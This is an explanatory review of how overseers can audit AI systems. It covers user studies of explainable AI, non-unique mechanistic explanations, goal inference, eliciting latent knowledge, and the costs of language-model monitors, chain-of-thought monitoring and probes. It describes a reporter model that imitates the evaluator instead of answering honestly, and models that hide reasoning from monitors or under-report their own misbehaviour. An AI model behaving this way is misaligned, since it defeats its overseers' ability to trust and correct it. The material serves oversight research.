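*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. Explanations may still make people feel safer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scoring sleep recordings rated their confidence at 9.1 with a transparent system and 7.8 with an opaque one. One participant said the transparent system saved time because they could rely on it to have marked everything important, but this kind of trust leads to errors of omission.

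*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for readability. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first detects a few features with familiar names, then combines them with simple weights. The model in this study used features such as time pressure or a request for a reply to classify emails as fraudulent or not. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the detected features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's verdict.

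This 13-point gain adds less to overall accuracy when the model makes fewer mistakes. The researchers arranged for the model to be wrong on 20% of the emails, so the gain on those emails raised overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. In ordinary testing the model was wrong on 7.7%, so the same gain would add only about one point. An overseer might still value it highly if each missed error did great harm.

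The result only partly carried over to a second task, telling two species of sparrow apart. Simply seeing the features gave no significant advantage on the birds the model got wrong. Participants in one group could also correct a feature, such as a striped chest the model had missed, and see how the verdict changed. Those who used this option were right 86% of the time overall, against 79% for people who saw only the verdict. But about a third of the group never used it, and those who did may already have been more motivated.

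### A weaker AI to keep people attentive

Another argument for a less accurate AI does not depend on readability. In 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans analysed how an organisation should divide decisions between people and AI when it also has to motivate the people. A very reliable AI gives people little reason to make an effort, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares to falling asleep at the wheel. The organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI.

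Dell'Acqua gives a simple version of this argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a recruiter can always reach the right decision by checking an application carefully, but finds the effort as unpleasant as a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will check only when the AI is less than 80% likely to be right. If the AI is right 70% of the time on every kind of application, the recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the AI is instead right 85% of the time, the recruiter stops checking and 15% of decisions are wrong.

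The argument depends on people being more accurate than the AI when they try. If careful recruiters were right only 72% of the time, the organisation would do better using the 85%-accurate AI without checking.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who judged applicants' mathematical ability from their job applications. The applications came from real people who had taken a maths test, so he could score each decision. He told recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was. The table adds his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

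| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the weaker AI, but there is much less evidence that they made better decisions. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point measure that also accounted for their confidence, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

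Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises the more damaging objection that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had always followed it. Their decisions were about 11 points less accurate than that. This pattern is common. In a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

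Collins also doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy figures. If so, an organisation could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

The attention argument is more plausible where people have information the AI lacks, or can easily recognise its mistakes once they look. It is less useful for cases that are hard for everyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where an AI had low confidence, the kind an organisation would be most likely to send to a human reviewer. People who saw the AI's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

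The argument also gives no specific reason to prefer readable models, since a weak black box might keep people just as alert. Making the weaker model readable could even undo the benefit if explanations lead people to follow it more. Asking people for their own judgement first, as in the third apartment experiment, may get them to pay attention without making the AI worse.

### Reading the model before anyone uses it

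Most participants in these experiments judged one case at a time, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less than a minute on each. An auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it can take longer, read the whole rule and look for cases where it would fail.

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiments, they noticed the model's large weight on bathrooms and used it to choose apartments that the model would overprice. Yet participants who could see the same weight beside those apartments did worse than those who could not. The pneumonia researchers also found the asthma error by reading a model, rather than by reviewing its predictions patient by patient.

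An auditor could also have found the bathroom problem in a black-box model by increasing an apartment's bathroom count and watching the predicted price rise. Such probing becomes harder when a model has many interacting inputs, and the auditor has to think of the right test.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) gave 42 people a task closer to an auditor's. Participants studied all the curves of an explainable boosting machine that predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted rentals with an average error of 99, compared with the model's 121. When asked where the model was most wrong, they chose the right range of values 33% of the time, compared with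 17% for guessing.

Even though these participants could see the whole model, they missed two-thirds of its weak spots. They did beat the model, but the study had no comparison group with a black box, and some of their success may have come from the practice or from common sense about cycling.

Some faults are almost impossible to see from individual cases. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) traces the high accuracy of many heart-disease models to two survey answers that reflect events after diagnosis. A doctor might find such a model's predictions impressively accurate, but the model would be much less useful for patients not yet diagnosed. Once the researchers removed the two answers, a readable model performed as well as boosted trees and tabular foundation models. They could also make the readable model fairer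 while keeping every change open to inspection.

None of these studies randomly assigned auditors to readable and opaque models, so the evidence that readability helps auditors consists of examples. It is still more encouraging than the evidence for users. Auditors can also pass their findings to users in a simpler form than the model itself. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment was based on the researchers' knowledge of where the model would fail, and it helped people whether or not they could see the weights. A hospital could have auditors read the model, then show doctors only its predictions, with warnings on the kinds of patient it is likely to get wrong. Doctors might then treat predictions without a warning as safe, so the hospital would also need to test how often doctors catch errors that the auditors missed.

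## Can the mechanism inside a large AI model be identified?

An auditor can inspect every curve of an explainable boosting machine, but nobody can read billions of neural network weights in the same way. An auditor with full access to a network can still copy every weight, switch off any part and run it again, whereas an economist sees prices and quantities and has to infer the process behind them. But a list of weights explains very little. An overseer needs a shorter description that predicts what the network will do in new conditions, and several conflicting descriptions may fit the same network.

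### Same training, different models

Overseers often judge a model by its score on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with similar scores can still differ substantially. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

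Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

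A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate on both tests, and its copies differed less on pixelated images. But on low-contrast images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

Underspecification differs from the asthma problem in the pneumonia project. The misleading asthma pattern was in the hospital records, so retraining would probably have produced the same mistake. With underspecification, identically trained models make different mistakes, and the training data give no reason to prefer one model over another.

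Structural models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. If infections grow at 0.3 a day, β could be 1.3 with D = 1, or 0.4 with D = 10. The first pair implies that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%.

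An epidemiologist can solve this by measuring how long patients stay infectious. Such evidence is harder to use with a neural network, because no single weight represents the length of an infection.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs and which of its parts run it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single answer. They used a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search thoroughly.

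One common approach starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs after researchers remove everything else. The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits. Researchers then interpret each neuron in a circuit, in this case as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

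Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and search for the neurons that carry it out. They change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Large language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can search these models exhaustively.

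*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. An overseer may therefore have the least reliable explanations for low-confidence answers, which most need checking.

### Explanations that are good enough

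Several explanations may be acceptable if they all serve the overseer's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, cites research that found high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training, while the neurons involved changed considerably. An overseer who only wants to know what kind of procedure a model follows may not care which neurons carry it out.

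*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes measuring how closely an explanation matches a network, and objects to treating the match as all or nothing. With such a measure, an overseer could accept an approximate explanation and know how approximate it is.

The choice of explanation matters more if the overseer wants to change the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so "A does it" and "B does it" both fit. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple. If an output of 1 is a dangerous action, an overseer who accepts the first explanation and switches off only A will not prevent it, because B still copies the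 input.

| Experiment, with an input of 1 | Actual output | Prediction of "A does it" | Prediction of "B does it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who believed the first explanation and disabled only A would not have prevented anything. The experiments in the middle two rows rule out both explanations and show that either component is enough. Further experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. If the overseer cannot run them, the paper recommends reporting all remaining explanations instead of choosing one.

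Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion along these lines that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Testing this thoroughly soon becomes impractical, because ten components can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, and 30 in more than a billion. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, so an explanation may be unique only relative to those experiments.

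The field has not settled on a standard for inferring a model's mechanisms from findings about its neurons and circuits. As recently as November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) proposed principles for doing so. It also argued that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from outside the model.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

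A network can predict very well without learning the process that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its force predictions.

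Under Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

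The comparison somewhat favored the second model. A light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Positions alone may therefore have given the transformer little information about the masses it needed to predict the force. But this would not explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

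The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game. They trained models to predict the next move from the moves so far, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Marschak advised economists to estimate only what a decision requires. These models had learned roughly what their training task required, which was not enough to answer different questions about the board.

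Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, much as the shipping researchers built an engineering formula into their hybrid model. The transformer's failure shows that an overseer cannot infer from accurate predictions that a model has learned the right mechanism. A language model trained on physics textbooks might not fail in the same way, since the transformer had trained only on coordinates.

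### Inferring goals from behaviour

An overseer may also want to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's reward function, the score it tries to maximise, from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

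Less trivial alternatives are harder to rule out. Economists face the same problem when they study firms that decide each year whether to enter or leave a market. Suppose two firms value next year's money at 90% of this year's.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 55 | 100 |
| Profit for each year of operation | 10 | 15 |
| Sale value on leaving | 0 | 50 |

Entering, operating the next year and leaving the year after is worth −55 + 0.9 × 10 = −46 to firm A and −100 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.81 × 50 = −46 to firm B. The two firms also get the same value from staying for two years, ten years or forever, so they will make the same choices, and no amount of data on those choices will distinguish them.

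In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that inferring goals from behaviour requires a model of how goals lead to behaviour. For people, that relationship is too complicated for a simple model to capture fully. For example, an analyst who assumes that someone always chooses the best option may mistake their errors for preferences.

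### Predictions that do not require knowing the goal

Some predictions are possible even though the firms' costs are not identified. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which ones, for models in which people or firms repeatedly choose from a list of options while considering the future. The response to a change can be predicted when all the payoffs that fit the past choices imply the same response.

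If the government gives each firm a fixed grant of 20 for entering, the one-year plan is worth −26 to both firms, so they still behave identically. If the government instead pays half the entry cost, the plan is worth −18.5 to firm A and 4 to firm B, so only firm B would enter for a single year. An economist who knew only the firms' past choices could predict the effect of the grant but not that of the percentage subsidy.

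| Change | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Adding a fixed, known amount to a payoff | Yes |
| Removing one of the options | Yes |
| Changing a payoff by a percentage | Generally not |
| Giving one group the payoffs of another | Generally not |
| Changing how actions affect future conditions | Generally not |

Extra assumptions can make more of these changes identifiable, if the assumptions are correct. The effect on people's welfare may remain unidentified even when behaviour is identified.

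Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied this to American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero, which data on land prices contradicted. With or without this assumption, the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But the two versions predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

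If the response is not identified, an analyst may still be able to calculate a range for it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) does this for three kinds of export subsidy. An earlier study had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry costs the lowest. This ranking held under weaker assumptions, provided that firms' sale values did not vary with conditions. Without that assumption, subsidising entry costs might be the best option.

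These results would apply to an AI system only if it consistently maximised a stable reward and the overseer had seen its choices in all the relevant situations. The overseer could then predict, without knowing the system's goals, how it would respond to losing an option or to a penalty of known size on the same scale as its reward. The last kind of change in the table, moving the system to a setting where the same actions have different consequences, often happens when a developer deploys a system.

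Watching behaviour in more than one setting can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward but different discount rates or environments narrows down that reward. If the firms valued next year's money at only 50% of this year's, the one-year plan would be worth −50 with firm A's payoffs and −80 with firm B's. An observer could then use the firms' choices to infer which payoffs they had.

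### A truthful reporter or a human simulator

The overseer could also ask the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks normal. To predict that video correctly, the AI may need internal information about the tampering. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

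They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that truthfully translates the AI's internal information would get all of these cases right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters are observationally equivalent on the training data, as the different weights were for the smoke-and-heat alarm. They disagree only when the video would fool a person.

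Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose the feedback is always correct during training but would sometimes be wrong elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any of the systems that do equally well in training. It may then produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and a real training method might happen to favour honesty.

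Mistakes in the training feedback make the problem worse. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and wrongly approves five that share a subtle flaw. A truthful model matches 995 of the labels, while one that imitates the engineer can match all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every system that performs optimally under this feedback will imitate the evaluator.

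More varied training cases might solve the problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds that, in a linear model, the ambiguity disappears if the cases people understand vary enough in the features that matter. This condition resembles the one Dufour and Hsiao give for identifying a combination of weights. But the features involved in fooling people may vary only in cases people do not understand.

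Developers could instead add a preference for honest reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the AI's internal state, since a truthful reporter has to use that state. But a dishonest reporter could also use it, as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, labelled by quality, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best oversight in its training.

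Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so they suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback on the model's internal workings. An overseer who did this would have to deal with the multiple explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

### Claims an overseer can still check

An overseer can make useful claims about a model without identifying a unique mechanism, as long as the overseer states which inputs and conditions each claim covers. For example, a safety team might test an eye-disease model on 300 randomly chosen scans from four types of camera and find no dangerous errors. If the true rate of dangerous errors were 1%, the team would get this result only about 5% of the time, so it could be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The claim would not extend to a fifth type of camera. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model of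 this kind, copies that behaved alike on familiar cameras differed on a new one. The team should also repeat the test if the developer retrains the model, even on the same data.

Claims about the inside of a model can have similar limits. In the example with two components, an overseer could report that, on the inputs tested, the dangerous output disappeared when both components were off and returned when either was on. The report wouldn't identify the mechanism, but an engineer could use it to decide which components to disable.

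If several mechanisms remain possible, the overseer can report a range of outcomes, as Manski recommends for policy. In the epidemic example, if patients stay infectious for one to ten days, 3% to 40% of the population will be infected at the peak. That range is precise enough for a hospital that can cope with 45%.

Such claims are harder to make about honesty, because the overseer needs cases where it knows the truth but the usual evaluator would be fooled. Developers can create some of these cases by tampering with the camera themselves, then ask the reporter what happened. If the reporter describes the tampering correctly, it is not just imitating someone who sees only the video. But it might still be imitating the developers, and the test covers only the tricks they thought of.

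## What does auditability cost when language models do the overseeing?

Someone still has to watch a model in use, however carefully an overseer tests it before release. An AI agent that writes software may take thousands of actions a day, far more than people can check. Some developers therefore use a second language model as a monitor, which reviews the agent's outputs, code or written reasoning and flags anything that looks dangerous.

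The overseer can make this arrangement easier to audit by changing the agent, the monitor or both. These changes may make the models less capable or increase the computation they need, and the monitor may miss more dangerous actions or raise more false alarms.

False alarms can cause a reviewer to miss dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer can properly examine 200 flagged actions a day but approves the rest unread. A monitor that catches nine of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones produces about 109 flags, so the reviewer can examine them all and sees all nine. A more sensitive monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 10% of the safe actions, producing about 1,009 flags. A reviewer who examines 200 of these at random will find only about two of the ten dangerous actions.

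*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires as flags accumulate. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more cases lets more danger through. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers.

### Removing most of a network's connections

One way to make a language model auditable is to train it with so few connections that people can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

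They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models (ordinary networks, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

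The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later part of the network copies that distinction to the end of the text. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Because a very long list dilutes this average, the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

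The sparse models, however, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If a dense monitor cost $1,000 a month to run, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both, but wider networks need more computation.

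Better engineering could reduce this inefficiency but probably not remove it. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that process blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Size is also a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described it as challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

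A less demanding option may be to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using extra layers to translate between the two models' internal activity. In an early test, Gao and colleagues altered the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

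A small circuit may still misrepresent the network it came from. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also found a circuit for a nonsense task: following a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The circuit had about 30 components and was over 95% accurate, though there was no reason for the original model to have learned the task.

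The replication also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because the first person is male. Every example used to find the circuit had one male and one female, so two rules fit equally well: match the first person's sex, or choose the opposite of the second person's. When both people were of the same sex, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been matching the first person. But the search often found a circuit that followed the other rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability.

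The replication attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training. It also switched components off instead of freezing them at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. An overseer should therefore trust a sparse circuit only after testing its predictions on cases not used to find it, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once while leaving the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its five layers had 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, but only eight could be active at a time. To measure how understandable the neurons were, they had another language model describe what activated each one, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text.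 These predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of a dense model that predicted the stories equally well, and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight would require a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. Moving from a dense model required a larger increase in width, since the dense model had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse one. Sparse activations still require far fewer resources than sparse weights, but the models tested were tiny, and nobody knows whether the same ratios would hold for one capable of monitoring an agent.

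### Sending predictions through named concepts

A different approach leaves most of the network opaque but makes its last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before it chooses each word, its internal state passes through a module that splits it into three parts:

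state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the researchers built by labelling text. The model learns the unnamed ones itself, to carry information the library lacks. The final score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from the three parts, so an overseer can see exactly how much each concept added.

Suppose the word "transfer" gets 2.0 points from named concepts such as banking, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that passes through concepts, which here is 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. But named concepts contribute only half of the score, so a high share does not guarantee that people can understand most of the model's reasons.

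The concept module adds little to the size of a large model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters when the main network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because the main network grows much faster than the module. The researchers also had to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with concepts, work that the parameter count doesn't include.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Some of that gap may reflect the shorter training, so it is not a clean estimate of the accuracy lost to auditability. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They concluded that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

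The evidence for this is a small difference in the exponents that describe how fast performance improves with computation, and the effect of that difference grows as computation increases. If one model's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.050) and the other's to C^(−0.049), where C is the amount of computation, the ratio between their errors would grow by about 0.7% for every thousandfold increase in C. An overseer could easily accept a gap of that size, but would need to know the actual exponents.

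The overseer can also use concepts to intervene. An engineer can suppress a concept by subtracting its contribution from the score of every word. Madsen and colleagues found that suppressing a concept about publishing this way made unrelated words such as "problem" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. To avoid this, they now subtract only the positive contributions.

Auditability may reduce accuracy even less when a monitor only has to sort text into categories, such as safe and dangerous. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its model classifies text as accurately as an equivalent black box. A more recent method, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), learns its concepts inside the network, so nobody has to list them beforehand. However, somebody then has to establish what each concept means.

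Models like these show the arithmetic of the final step but not how the network detects each concept, which still happens in layers that nobody can read. If the "banking" concept also responds to text about rivers, the concept's label will be misleading even though the sum is exact.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it without any new architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade whether a person could follow this written reasoning and whether it included all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both.

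Written reasoning can be clear and complete without being the real cause of the answer, so researchers also test whether it reveals influences they have planted. For example, they ask a question many times with and without a hint that suggests one answer. If the hint changes the answers, a monitor that sees the reasoning but not the final answer should be able to detect the hint's influence. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of these tests in 2025, and other developers now use them.

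The scoring has to penalise both missed cases and false alarms. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of the tests to 12 models, describes one such score:

score = √(share of true cases flagged × share of other cases left unflagged).

A monitor that flags 90% of true cases but also 40% of the others scores √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. One that flags everything scores zero because it correctly clears none of the others.

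*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports Guan and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. An overseer might therefore replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per word and writes five times as much, the total cost is the same. The switch makes sense only if the extra reasoning makes up for the smaller model's lower ability, which the overseer would have to test on the specific task.

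DiffusionGemma wrote less than Gemma, the model it was compared with, in every test, yet was about as easy to monitor, so monitorability depends on more than length. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that general ability was only weakly related to monitorability, and that the relationship varied by model and subject. Training one small model to follow instructions made its reasoning much easier to monitor but substantially reduced its performance. Making reasoning readable can therefore reduce a model's capability as well as require more computing.

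Developers have begun to report these tests for their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. The two performed equally well when the monitor had to reconstruct the steps of a task, and in one test of whether a model was gaming its task. This suggests that Beam is no harder to monitor than GLM-5.3-Flash in these respects, but both could still be hard to monitor.

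The written reasoning is still a signal, not an identified mechanism, because different internal computations could produce the same text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents some evidence that the signal is hard to fake. It treats this as good for safety, since a model that cannot control its reasoning will find it harder to hide something from a monitor. But across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the link between control and monitorability depended on the type of control and the test, so an overseer has to measure monitorability directly.

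Asking the model to report its own misbehaviour is a poor substitute. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools to alert an AI or human monitor. On average, they reported about 16% of the cases that warranted an alert, and never the most serious ones. Stronger instructions made them use the tools more often but did not change this.

Outside overseers may not have access to a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked developers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered full or summarised reasoning, but some of its models omitted it by default. A regulator that relies on summaries has to trust that they reflect the original reasoning accurately.

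### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. A linear probe, typically a logistic regression, needs about 4,096 multiplications per token if it reads 4,096 numbers from inside the model. A language model monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly two million times as many.

This saving need not reduce accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes' average AUC on real conversations of other kinds was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes beat larger language models, including GPT-4o mini, at recognising harmful requests. These language models are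 old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones might do better.

An overseer can use both a probe and a language-model monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends using a probe as a first filter and passing only what it flags to a monitor that uses more compute. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes. Suppose also that the language-model monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, while the probe catches 95% and wrongly flags 20%, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

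| | Language model alone | Probe, then language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the language model reads | 1,000,000 | 200,750 |
| High-stakes conversations caught | 900 | 855 |
| High-stakes conversations missed | 100 | 145 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 3,996 |

The filter cuts the language model's work and the false alarms by about 80%, but misses 45 more high-stakes conversations. The overseer could use some of the saved compute to run a better language model, or lower the probe's threshold so it misses fewer of them.

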